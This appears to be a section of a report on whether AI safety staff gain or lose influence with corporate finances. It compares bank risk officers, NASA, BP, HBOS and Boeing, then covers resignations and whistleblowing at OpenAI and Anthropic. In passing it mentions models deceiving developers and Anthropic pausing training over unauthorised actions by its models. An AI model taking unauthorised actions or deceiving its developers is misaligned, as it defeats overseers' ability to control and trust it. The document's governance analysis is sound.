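Some AI safety work resembles reactor maintenance, because it also makes the product easier to sell. But a reactor's owner loses money from the first hour of a shutdown, whereas a dangerous model usually keeps running. The scandal over Grok's images, for example, did not reduce its downloads.

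### Spending on social aims

*The Corporate Social Performance–Financial Performance Link* (Waddock and Graves, 1997) tested whether money makes companies more responsible by comparing the finances of large American companies with outside ratings of how they treated employees, communities and the environment. Companies with better past financial results had higher ratings, as the theory of slack predicts. But companies with higher ratings also had better financial results afterwards, so good management could explain both.

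Hong, Kubik and Scheinkman (2012), in *Financial Constraints on Corporate Goodness*, used the internet share boom of the late 1990s to tackle this problem. High share prices made it easier for companies that had been short of finance to raise money, whether or not their managers had improved. These companies' ratings temporarily rose compared with those of companies that had never had trouble raising money.

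This is good evidence that companies spend more on worthy projects during a boom, and it suggests that those projects are at risk afterwards. It is weaker evidence about the influence of safety staff, because a company can improve its rating by giving more to charity or offering better benefits, neither of which delays a product.

### The standing of risk managers at banks

A bank's risk managers are in much the same position as safety staff at an AI company. They try to limit dangers that earn money for their colleagues until something goes wrong. Ellul and Yerramilli collected public filings from 72 of the 100 largest American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009 they recorded:

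- whether the bank had a chief risk officer or an equivalent
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- that person's pay, excluding shares and options, as a fraction of the chief executive's total pay
- whether an independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average bank's.

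The risk management index combines the six measures using principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the weights that capture as much of their shared variation as possible. A high score means that risk managers rank high in the company and the board supervises risk closely.

Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 did better in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. They had fewer bad loans and higher profits, and their shares lost less on the worst trading days. A bank one standard deviation higher on the index lost about 11% less on those days, after adjusting for size and other differences. Wells Fargo, for example, had scored 1.27, while Citigroup, which needed a government rescue, had scored 0.48. The index was far from a perfect guide. Wachovia scored 0.83, above the average of about 0.67, but it nearly collapsed in 2008 and was bought by Wells Fargo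 as a result.

Ellul and Yerramilli accepted that cautious banks both take fewer risks and appoint strong risk managers, which could explain the link with smaller losses. To reduce this problem, they compared each bank with itself over time. In a separate test, they predicted a bank's score from the changes that other banks of similar size had made years earlier. The link remained, though the second test gave less precise estimates.

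When the researchers separated the risk officer's relative pay from the quality of the board's supervision, smaller losses and fewer bad loans in the crisis were linked mainly to better supervision. The officer's relative pay was linked mainly to higher profits. The findings most relevant to AI safety, those on losses and bad loans, may therefore depend on experienced, active directors rather than on the influence of the staff below them.

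### Did profits change their standing?

The same data provide a rare test of whether success gives risk managers more influence, and the effect was tiny. When a bank's return on assets rose by one percentage point, enough to roughly double an average bank's profits, its index rose the next year by about 0.016, or about 6% of a standard deviation. A rising share price was associated with a slightly lower index, although this result was barely significant. These results give little support to either view of prosperity.

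The years of easy credit before the crisis also show why counting job titles can mislead.

| Year | Banks with a chief risk officer | Officer is an executive | Officer among five best paid | Pay relative to chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 91% | 55% | 32% | 35% |
| 2005 | 92% | 63% | 30% | 28% |
| 2007 | 97% | 49% | 28% | 26% |
| 2009 | 100% | 65% | 44% | 31% |

Almost every bank in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a chief risk officer by 2007, but fewer of these officers were executives than two years earlier, and their pay had fallen relative to the chief executive's. Some of the fall in relative pay may come from how Ellul and Yerramilli calculated it. They left out the risk officer's shares and options but used the chief executive's total pay, so generous share awards to the chief executive would lower the ratio. This would not explain the drop in executive rank, although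 the sample also changed a little from year to year.

Risk officers regained rank after the crisis, which fits the view that accidents matter more than money. Similarly, after Russia's debt crisis of 1998, when many banks suffered heavy losses, the share of banks with a chief risk officer rose from 61% in 1999 to 74% in 2000. Yet the banks that had suffered most in 1998 did not strengthen their risk management more than the others. Ellul and Yerramilli think a 1999 law that let banks enter new businesses may also have contributed to the rise. An accident at one AI company might likewise change practice across the industry without making that company more careful than its competitors.

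Banks with strong risk management had higher share returns during the crisis, but not in normal years, so investors gave banks little encouragement to prepare for one. A risk officer who asked for more authority in 2005 could not have pointed to higher returns at banks with stronger risk management.

After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required many banks to have a risk committee and some to have a chief risk officer reporting directly to both the chief executive and the committee. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk* considers the possibility that banks comply but treat such requirements as "nothing more than a nuisance". In May 2018, a decade after the crisis, Congress raised the threshold for the risk committee requirement to $50 billion in assets, so the federal mandate applied to fewer banks.

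### Regulators, records and known hazards

Accidents are an imperfect measure of how much influence safety staff have. A factory can reduce injuries by buying a safer machine without consulting its safety manager, and a mine can have more injuries in a boom even though its safety manager wins more arguments than before. Only the bank data measure the staff's standing separately from outcomes, and they do so through rank and pay, which are indirect evidence of influence over particular decisions.

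Money probably affects safety less in these industries than it would without regulation. An airline that loses money still has to meet federal standards, so it can cut only the safety spending above that minimum. AI companies have more freedom to cut, so a shortage of cash could do more damage. On the other hand, airlines know that better maintenance prevents crashes, while AI companies know much less about which spending would stop a highly capable model from deceiving its developers. Extra money might therefore buy less safety at an AI company, and a cut might remove work that was achieving little.

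It is also unclear which financial measure to use for an AI company. A young developer that loses money would look troubled by operating margin even if investors had just given it billions. Cohn and Wardlaw's results suggest looking at debt as well as cash. Like debt, Anthropic's computing commitments oblige the company to keep paying if sales disappoint, and they could make a company with plenty of cash behave like a heavily indebted one.

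Finally, there are too few AI companies for a study like Rose's. She had 726 yearly airline records, while five AI developers followed for ten years would provide 50. If each record were as informative as hers, the standard error would be about 2.0 instead of 0.54, and an effect of the size she found would be impossible to distinguish from chance. The AI records would also be less informative, because airlines have to report their crashes, while an AI company may not notice a model's failure or may keep it secret.

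## Safety and risk officers under pressure at NASA, BP, HBOS and Boeing

Accident investigators can read memos and question witnesses under oath, so they can sometimes establish what a safety officer warned of and who decided to go ahead anyway, which counts of crashes and injuries cannot show. Inquiries into NASA, the oil company BP, the British bank HBOS and the aircraft maker Boeing all covered people whose jobs resemble those of AI safety staff. BP and HBOS were making large profits when they ignored the warnings they received. NASA's Shuttle programme was short of money before its second disaster, and Boeing had trouble both in a boom and during years of losses.

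### NASA's silent safety staff

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its boosters. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, noticed after many hours of testimony that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff, and it titled its chapter about them "The Silent Safety Program".

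The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned NASA on a conference call that cold weather could freeze the O-rings. Thiokol executives and managers at NASA's Marshall centre rejected calls for a delay, according to *Power to Explore*, a history of the centre. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the call, and none sat on the team that made the main decisions during the countdown.

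NASA's safety staff were badly placed to object. At Marshall, which managed the boosters, the head of reliability reported to the director who oversaw hardware development. At the Kennedy launch site, most safety offices reported to the managers responsible for getting the Shuttle ready to fly. NASA's chief engineer oversaw safety for the whole agency with a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of the working week on Shuttle safety and reliability, and another spent a tenth.

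The staff had also missed a warning in their own records, so more authority would not have helped them. The joint had one O-ring problem in the first nine flights, but from the tenth flight onwards more than half the missions had a problem. Marshall's head of quality told the Rogers Commission that if anyone had assembled the figures properly, "the data just jumps off the page at you". In 1983 the safety director at Johnson, another NASA centre, had even proposed the rule change that ended Marshall's duty to report flight-safety problems to the Shuttle's programme managers. He later described it as an attempt to streamline the system.

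Marshall's safety workforce shrank while the number of flights rose, even though NASA's budget was about 16% larger in 1985 than in 1975 after inflation, judging by figures in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). The commission attributed the cuts to NASA's decision to declare the Shuttle "operational" in 1982, after its first test flights, and to managers' belief that routine flights needed less checking. NASA cut safety staff because the flights had gone well, much as Rasmussen's model of drift would predict.

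NASA created a safety office at its headquarters that summer. But the office's head had no direct authority over safety staff at the centres, who still got most of their funding from the programmes they checked. Government auditors criticised this arrangement in 1990, but NASA kept it.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that the Shuttle programme lost about 40% of its purchasing power in the decade before the accident. Its workforce, including contractors, fell from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002, and its headquarters staff fell from 120 to 12. In 1995 an advisory committee led by Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early space flight, called the Shuttle "a mature and reliable system" and recommended cutting safety staff "without reducing safety". NASA's outside safety panel replied that this smacked of complacency. José Garcia, a senior engineer at Kennedy Space Center, wrote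 to President Clinton that NASA was removing the second team of engineers who checked the first team's work. Daniel Goldin, the head of NASA, had already told an audience that talk of budget cuts harming Shuttle safety was "a bunch of crap".

Roy Bridges, the director of Kennedy Space Center, threatened to resign unless NASA reversed the cuts to his staff, especially safety staff. By early 2000, several studies had convinced NASA's leaders that the cuts had gone too far, and the agency began to hire again. It is unclear how much Bridges's threat contributed.

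During Columbia's launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck its wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage, but Shuttle managers refused, so the engineers had to prove there was a danger without the evidence they needed. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing seven people. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the safety staff present at the relevant meetings had been "largely silent". The Shuttle programme "bought" safety services from NASA's centres, so it decided how much checking to pay for. One manager at Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the programme and headquarters at once, and was supposed to independently assess his own work.

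### A technical authority with its own money

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had expected to find that NASA had fixed the problems of 1986. It concluded that better procedures would not be enough and recommended moving power to a new technical authority. This authority would be responsible for the Shuttle's technical requirements, and only it could grant waivers (permission to fly with a part that did not meet those requirements). It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that each Shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

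The model came partly from the US Navy. After the submarine Thresher sank in 1963, the Navy set up the SUBSAFE programme to certify that its submarines could survive flooding. Managers who build or run submarines cannot relax a SUBSAFE requirement unless two other organisations agree, one that owns the requirement and another that checks compliance. The board described the programme as relatively immune to budget pressure. It also admired the Navy's nuclear propulsion organisation, whose director serves for at least eight years and which had by then operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident.

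The board's third example was the Aerospace Corporation, a government-funded research centre that checks Air Force rockets from design to launch and writes a formal letter when it considers one ready. The board credited this work with helping reduce the failure rate to 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. Differences between the rockets and their builders may explain some of that gap.

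NASA first carried out the recommendation by having its chief engineer give "warrants" to individual experts, who were funded from a central pool and could set technical requirements for a system such as the Shuttle's engines. In 2006 a new head of NASA, Michael Griffin, moved this authority into the centres' engineering departments. Programme managers still could not change a safety requirement, and a dispute could go up a separate chain of command to Griffin. But many of the people who held the authority now worked in the same departments as the engineers doing the programme's work, which was closer to the old arrangement than the board had wanted.

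Opinions on the result differed from the start. A group that reviewed NASA's preparations to fly again thought the agency had met the intent of the board's management recommendations, according to a report on the news site SpaceRef. In another text on SpaceRef, reviewers said the organisational problems were "still pervasive" in human spaceflight. The authority has lasted, and NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describes three branches, for engineering, safety and health. In 2018 a council of senior managers reviewed the system and voted to keep its structure and independent funding, according to NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018).

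Several thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner capsule in June 2024 as it carried two astronauts to the International Space Station, and for a time the crew could not fully control it. NASA then had to decide whether to bring the astronauts home in the capsule. Investigators later heard of shouting in meetings, people berating safety engineers on muted microphones and managers ignoring dissent (Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026)). In February 2026, NASA admitted that its wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering decisions.

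Yet NASA sent the capsule home empty. Despite what the safety engineers had to put up with, the cautious side won the decision that could have killed someone, which it had not done in 1986 or 2003. The technical authority may have helped, and the memory of two lost crews probably did too. NASA also had another company's capsule available, which made caution much easier than it would have been for Columbia.

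The future of NASA's technical authority is less certain. NASA reported that its outside safety panel listed technical authority, staffing and budgets among the agency's biggest challenges. The panel asked for assured independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards, enough resources and lasting support from leaders, according to Military Aerospace's *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*. Budget cuts were about to reduce NASA's staff to its smallest size since 1960, according to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*. Staff cuts can leave an engineer with the formal right to refuse a waiver but too few colleagues to help work out whether to refuse it.

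### BP cuts costs at a profitable company

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower while restarting it. Flammable liquid poured out of a vent and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. BP had made a profit of more than $15 billion the year before. But the US Chemical Safety Board found that BP had told its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25% after it merged with Amoco, the previous owner of Texas City, at the end of 1998. In 2004 BP asked them to aim for another 25%.

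The merger also broke up Amoco's central group for process safety, the work of preventing fires, explosions and toxic leaks. BP spread the group's duties among several departments. At Texas City the safety staff worked for refinery managers, who had to meet the cost targets.

Several people gave warnings that turned out to be accurate. In late 2004 the refinery's manager, Don Parus, showed senior executives a presentation on the people who had died at the site over the previous 30 years. A survey he commissioned from consultants found that workers were exceptionally afraid of a catastrophe. The safety department's business plan for 2005, presented eight days before the explosion, listed a death at the site within the next 12 to 18 months as a risk. Parus ran the whole refinery and had far more authority than most safety staff, but even he could not get the old equipment replaced in time.

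BP strongly disagreed with parts of the Chemical Safety Board's report and denied that budget cuts had caused the explosion. A separate panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, judged BP's motives more kindly, reporting in January 2007 that everyone from directors to hourly workers seemed to have acted in good faith. Executives had seen the rate of personal injuries, such as slips and cuts, fall and assumed that the risk of explosions was falling too. If the panel was right, the safety staff lost partly because the company's preferred safety statistic contradicted them.

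BP accepted the Baker panel's recommendations and appointed an outside monitor for its American refineries, but safety improved only partly. In 2009 the US workplace-safety regulator proposed a fine of $87 million, mostly because BP had not fixed hazards at Texas City that it had agreed to fix. The following April the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which BP had hired, exploded, killing 11 people and threatening the company's survival. Only after this second disaster, five years after Texas City, BP created a safety division that reported directly to the chief executive. The division had its own experts inside the operating businesses and the power to intervene in their work.

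### HBOS dismisses its head of regulatory risk

HBOS was formed by the merger of Halifax and Bank of Scotland in 2001 and grew fast, with annual pre-tax profit reaching £5.7 billion in 2006. Paul Moore, its head of group regulatory risk, was responsible for making sure the bank followed the regulator's rules. He reported to the finance director and could take concerns to the board's audit committee, but he could not stop a product or a loan.

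In 2004 Moore's team reviewed how HBOS's retail bank sold its products. He later told Parliament he had warned the board that the bank was growing too fast and that its sales culture was out of balance with its controls. The Financial Services Authority, then the regulator, had expressed a similar worry about the retail division. In November 2004 the chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed Moore. The bank then gave the top risk job to an executive who had run sales and had never been a risk manager.

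The bank, however, said that it had reorganised the department and no longer needed Moore's post. When he alleged that it had dismissed him for his warnings, it asked the accountants KPMG to investigate. KPMG found no evidence for his claim and considered the new appointment reasonable. Some colleagues had complained about his manner in meetings. The regulator accepted these findings. Moore objected that KPMG, as the bank's auditor, had an interest in keeping the client. He settled his legal claim and signed a confidentiality agreement, which he broke in 2009 by giving evidence to a parliamentary committee. Crosby, by then deputy chairman of the regulator, denied the allegations and resigned the next day.

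HBOS had nearly collapsed a few months earlier, and Lloyds TSB had taken it over with government support. In 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards found that HBOS's risk staff had lower status than staff in the divisions that made the money, and that successive heads of risk lacked experience and hoped to be promoted to jobs elsewhere in the bank. It called these weaknesses "a matter of design, not accident", and held Crosby responsible for the design. The findings did not show that Moore had foreseen the bank's failure, because he had worried most about retail selling, while the largest losses, about £25 billion, came from loans to companies.

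Prosperity therefore did not protect the risk officers at HBOS. With profits rising, the bank could easily dismiss one, and for nearly four years its results made him appear wrong. HBOS is an extreme case of the pattern suggested by the American bank data, in which higher profits barely changed the standing of risk managers. Since 2016, British rules have required the chief risk officer of a large bank to have the regulator's approval and be personally accountable to it. The bank must also name a director to oversee its protection of whistleblowers.

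### Boeing's engineers and the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. These employees have more formal power than the safety and risk staff at BP or HBOS, because they can refuse to certify a design. But since 2009 Boeing has chosen and managed its own. Before that, they dealt more directly with the FAA.

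Boeing was doing very well when it developed the 737 MAX. Its revenue passed $100 billion in 2018, and it spent more than $40 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2019. But it was also worried about Airbus, and had launched the MAX hurriedly in 2011 after Airbus brought out a more efficient competitor and one of Boeing's most loyal customers decided to buy it.

The MAX had new software that could push the nose down if a sensor indicated the aircraft was climbing too steeply. In 2015 one of the certifying engineers asked colleagues whether a single failed sensor could trigger it, and Boeing kept the design. According to a 2020 report by the transport committee of the House of Representatives, several certifying engineers knew that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake in a simulator, long enough to lose the aircraft. None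 of them told the FAA, and no rule required them to. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the certifying engineers who answered said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died.

Congress responded in 2020 with a law requiring the FAA to approve each certifying engineer individually and forbidding managers to interfere with them. Boeing moved these engineers under separate managers and formed a safety committee on its board. By then it was losing money, as it did every year from 2019 to 2024. In February 2024 an expert panel requested by Congress found the new structure better, but said Boeing could still retaliate against certifying engineers through their salaries and the rankings that decide who is laid off first. The threat of being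 laid off matters most at a company in trouble, and in October 2024 Boeing announced that it would cut a tenth of its workforce.

Some pressure on certifying engineers continued. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations in late 2023 and early 2024. It said an employee had pressed one of these engineers to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on time, although the engineer had decided the aircraft did not meet the standards.

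During that period, on 5 January 2024, a panel that filled an unused doorway blew out of a MAX in flight. Nobody died. Workers at the factory had removed the panel and put it back without its four bolts. No one had recorded the removal, so the inspectors did not know to check the panel. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing's training, guidance and oversight, and also criticised the FAA. A stronger right to stop work would not have prevented this accident, because the inspectors, like the safety staff at Marshall, never received the information they needed.

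The FAA's own powers worked better than those it had delegated. It grounded the MAX in the United States for 20 months after the second crash. After the panel blew out, it limited production to 38 aircraft a month, and it raised the limit to 42 only in October 2025. Boeing badly needed the revenue but could do little about the grounding or the limit.

Boeing's Starliner troubles suggest that the lesson applies beyond airliners. The company had a fixed-price contract and by 2025 had absorbed most of the extra costs, which exceeded $2 billion, so it had good reason to want a successful flight. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) quotes remarks from February 2026 in which NASA's new head, Jared Isaacman, admitted that "limited-touch" supervision had left the agency without the knowledge to certify the capsule with confidence.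 Boeing said that month that it had made "significant cultural changes" since the flight. NASA plans to turn some contractor jobs back into government ones to rebuild lost expertise.

### Reporting lines, budgets and the power to stop work

| Officers | Reported to | Paid for by | Outside backing | Power to stop work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA safety staff, 1986 | Often the managers they checked | Largely the programmes they checked | Advisory panel | Launch constraints, which managers could lift |
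| NASA safety staff, 2003 | Centre and programme managers | Largely the Shuttle programme | Advisory panel | A signature before launch |
| NASA technical authorities, 2024 | Separate chain up to the head of NASA | Separate funds | Advisory panel | Could refuse waivers |
| BP safety staff, 2005 | Refinery managers | The refinery | Regulator that seldom inspected in depth | None of their own |
| HBOS regulatory risk, 2004 | Finance director | The bank | Regulator that relied on the bank's review | None |
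| Boeing certifying engineers, 2018 | Boeing managers | Boeing | FAA | Could refuse to certify |
| Navy submarine safety | Separate from programme managers | Largely protected from programme budgets | The Navy's leadership | Could withhold certification |

In these cases, safety officers kept or lost their influence regardless of the organisation's finances. They lost arguments at a booming bank, a very profitable oil company and a Shuttle programme that had lost two-fifths of its purchasing power. But financial shortage and plenty tended to harm them in different ways. In the 1990s NASA removed the people who did the checking, while HBOS kept a risk department but put someone more agreeable in charge.

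Separate funding most clearly distinguishes the examples in which safety staff kept all or part of their influence. The Navy's submarine officers, the Aerospace Corporation and NASA's present technical authorities do not depend for their budgets on the managers they check. The power to stop work helped much less on its own. Boeing's engineers had that power but worked for people who could lower their pay. In 1985 Marshall imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar to flying, because of damage to an O-ring in another joint. It then lifted the constraint for each flight in turn, without telling the managers above it. A rule that stops work seems to hold only if exceptions are decided by someone other than the person in a hurry to proceed.

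Outside backing mattered when the outsiders had their own information. The British regulator shared some of Moore's worries but relied on a review that HBOS had commissioned, and the FAA depended on Boeing's engineers for information about the MAX. Among AI developers, OpenAI's decision to put its safety teams under a research executive resembles the arrangement at Marshall in 1986. The outside evaluators that began working inside OpenAI in November 2026 look more like the Aerospace Corporation, provided OpenAI cannot end their access or funding when it dislikes their conclusions.

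These comparisons rest on a biased sample, because governments hold inquiries into disasters and seldom into launches that went well. If nine companies in ten paid their safety staff from the budgets of the departments those staff check, about nine disasters in ten would happen at such companies even if the arrangement made no difference. Hindsight also makes some warnings look better than they were. Investigators found Garcia's letter because a shuttle was lost more than seven years after he wrote it, and nobody has collected the letters from engineers who were equally alarmed and turned out to be wrong. The Columbia board's comparison with the Navy has the opposite bias, because the board chose the Navy for its success. SUBSAFE may work because of its separate budget, or because the Navy has no customers waiting for delivery and no commercial competitors.

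## Whether resigning, speaking out and whistleblowing give safety staff leverage

Roy Bridges threatened to resign from NASA, and Paul Moore of HBOS took his story to Parliament. AI safety staff have also left or threatened to leave, and have complained to managers, colleagues, the press and legislators.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it ("exit") or try to change it from inside ("voice"). Managers take a complaint more seriously if the person making it could credibly leave. But the people who care most about quality, who are often the best at complaining, tend to leave first. Hirschman had noticed this in Nigeria, where the railways stayed bad despite competition from lorries, because the customers who would have complained most had switched to the roads and the state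 covered the railways' losses.

A single resignation can determine whether most of a team signs an objection. In an invented example, five people in a safety team of 20 will sign a written objection whatever anyone else does, and the other 15 will sign only if at least five colleagues already have. All 20 sign. If one of the five resigns beforehand, only the remaining four sign. But if that resignation angers one of the 15 enough to sign unconditionally, there are again five unconditional signers, the other 14 join them, and the objection gets 19 signatures.

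Hirschman also saw that some people cannot fully leave an organisation. A researcher who thinks AI might kill a great many people is in as much danger from her former employer's models after she resigns as before, so she has reason to keep fighting from outside. Hirschman warned that the more harm an organisation might do, the easier it is for such people to believe that they must stay to prevent the worst. A researcher who would lose $5 million of unvested equity by resigning also has a financial reason to believe this.

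Equity affects both sides of the argument. Before it vests, executives may doubt any threat to leave, but the people who care most are still there to complain. After a share sale, the threat is more believable, but some staff will leave whatever the company does, to rest or to start their own companies. Executives gain nothing by giving in to someone who is going anyway. If p is the chance that staff leave when executives overrule them, and r is the chance that they leave even when executives agree, the company yields when

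(p − r) × C > D,

where C is again the cost of losing the staff and D the cost of the delay. In the earlier invented boom, a share sale raised p to 0.3 and the company yielded, because C was $200 million and D only $40 million. If the sale also raises r to 0.15, giving in saves an expected $30 million, and executives overrule the staff. A share sale could therefore lead to many resignations without giving anyone more influence.

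### Leaving OpenAI

The most consequential departure came around the start of 2021, when Dario Amodei, then a vice-president of research at OpenAI, left with several colleagues to found Anthropic. This probably did not make OpenAI more careful, since the company lost some of its most safety-minded senior people and released ChatGPT less than two years later. But later dissenters could continue the same research at Anthropic, which made their threats to leave more credible. Anthropic also became OpenAI's closest rival, and much of the pressure on safety staff since then has come from that rivalry.

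Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 and Jan Leike in May. Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, argued that such departures should alarm outsiders because the people leaving gave up the best models to study, a great deal of money, and a good position from which to warn the world if something dangerous appeared. In Salib's view, someone who sincerely feared AI would give these up only if staying had become useless. Salib also thought it unlikely that OpenAI had outgrown the safety team, because Leike and Ilya Sutskever could have moved to equally well-paid work on making models more capable.

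This reasoning fits Kokotajlo better than Leike. Within days of Salib's article, Leike joined Anthropic, where he could do much the same research on another company's frontier models. His resignation still signalled what he thought of OpenAI, but it didn't signal that he was willing to give up his work.

OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* described the committee as the company's attempt to meet the concerns on its own terms. The committee can now veto releases, a lasting formal power that the resignations may have helped create. But OpenAI was also under pressure from the earlier board fight, which had damaged confidence in its oversight.

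The people who stayed had fewer senior allies. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, the first head of its Preparedness team, to other work. A former senior employee quoted in *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* said that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role who was "empowered at all". This is one person's judgment, but it is what Hirschman's argument predicts.

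Staff who left could at least say more. After resigning that October, Miles Brundage contradicted Sam Altman by arguing publicly for cooperation with China on AI safety. He also warned that zero-sum thinking encourages companies to cut corners.

### The terms OpenAI withdrew

Kokotajlo's departure also helped change OpenAI's rules on criticism. The company had asked departing employees to promise never to disparage it, and in many cases never to mention that promise. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity or missing later chances to sell it, so employees were free to speak only after selling their shares. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth.

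The news site Vox reported the terms on 17 May 2024. Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. On 23 May the company told former employees that it would not cancel vested equity. It also released them from their promise not to disparage OpenAI, unless OpenAI had made the same promise to them. That July, Anthropic admitted that some of its own severance agreements had contained similar terms, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

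OpenAI conceded within a week, during a boom, to a few people who had already left. Dropping the terms delayed no product, and keeping them would have hurt recruitment and invited lawsuits. D in the bargaining condition was close to zero, so even weak pressure was enough.

In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from contacting the commission. Improve the News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers Allege NDAs Prevent Airing of Safety Concerns* also cited reports that OpenAI had rushed its safety tests to meet a May release date. Two members of Congress from Massachusetts asked OpenAI how it handled whistleblowers, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Ask OpenAI To Disclose Safety Processes*.

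### From the right to warn to two state prosecutors

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted researchers to be able to raise concerns inside the company and in public without fear of retaliation, as The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024) reported. They asked companies for four commitments:

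- to stop banning criticism that concerns risks
- to let staff report anonymously to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body
- to support open criticism
- not to punish anyone who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

The last of these is the most demanding, because it lets the employee judge when the other routes have failed. A company could reasonably worry that an employee would publish details useful to hackers or rivals. The signatories answered that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, but much of what worried them was legal. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

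Safety staff often speak out late. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a cycle at technology companies in which executives first favour a safety team, then lose interest and cut its funding as commercial pressure grows. Some members speak out, and the company dissolves the team and announces that safety is now everyone's responsibility. If this order is typical, staff go public after losing most of their bargaining power, and the failure of their protests is weak evidence of what earlier protests might have achieved.

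Former staff had more success when they appealed to someone with authority over the company. In April 2025 a group of former OpenAI employees and outside experts urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company, as Center for AI Safety's *AISN 53 An open letter attempts to block OpenAI* reported. About two weeks later, after discussions with both attorneys general, OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control. The attorneys general had been examining the plan for months, so the letter was not the sole cause. But OpenAI needed their agreement, and they later required the nonprofit to focus on safety.

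### Two resignations in the autumn of 2026

Jacob Coxon announced on 7 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, so he was a safety advocate but not a member of safety staff. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, according to Nolan. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff had but were caught in a race because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

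Two senior colleagues who stayed then publicly supported him. Samuel Marks wrote that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that could "nudge" them towards better behaviour. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

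Coxon's exit therefore encouraged voice, whereas Hirschman might have expected exit to reduce it. Both men spoke while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, when a company would normally want its staff to be quiet. They may have risked less than it seems, because Anthropic's leaders have said for years that AI could be catastrophic. An employee who said that a particular Anthropic model was too dangerous to release would test the company's tolerance much more.

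None of this visibly changed what Anthropic did. It had already paused some training to investigate unauthorised actions by its models, so Coxon cannot have caused that pause. Anthropic's shares began trading ten weeks after his announcement.

David Robinson's resignation in October concerned his own work more directly. He had overseen OpenAI's safety reports, and his leaving meant that someone else would oversee the next one. He told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the company's culture was broken. OpenAI shelved Astra's launch that week because of failed tests, and it was already arguing for structured safety documentation before he published his essay. Robinson and some of OpenAI's leaders wanted similar things, but an outsider can't tell whether his resignation made them act sooner.

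### A thousand signatures

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The number of signatories grew to 1,171 and later, by Nolan's count, to more than 1,300.

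*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) explains that the signatories wanted the option to slow down if it became necessary, but did not ask anyone to do so immediately. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement. Its signatories included Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety. The signatories far outnumbered the full-time safety staff Olson had counted, so most of them probably did other work.

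The signatures are poor evidence that staff can influence their leaders, because the leaders signed too. The opponents of Project Maven had asked their employer to give up a contract, whereas the 2026 statement contained no request to employers. John Schulman, now chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, noted this gap in his comment and said he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

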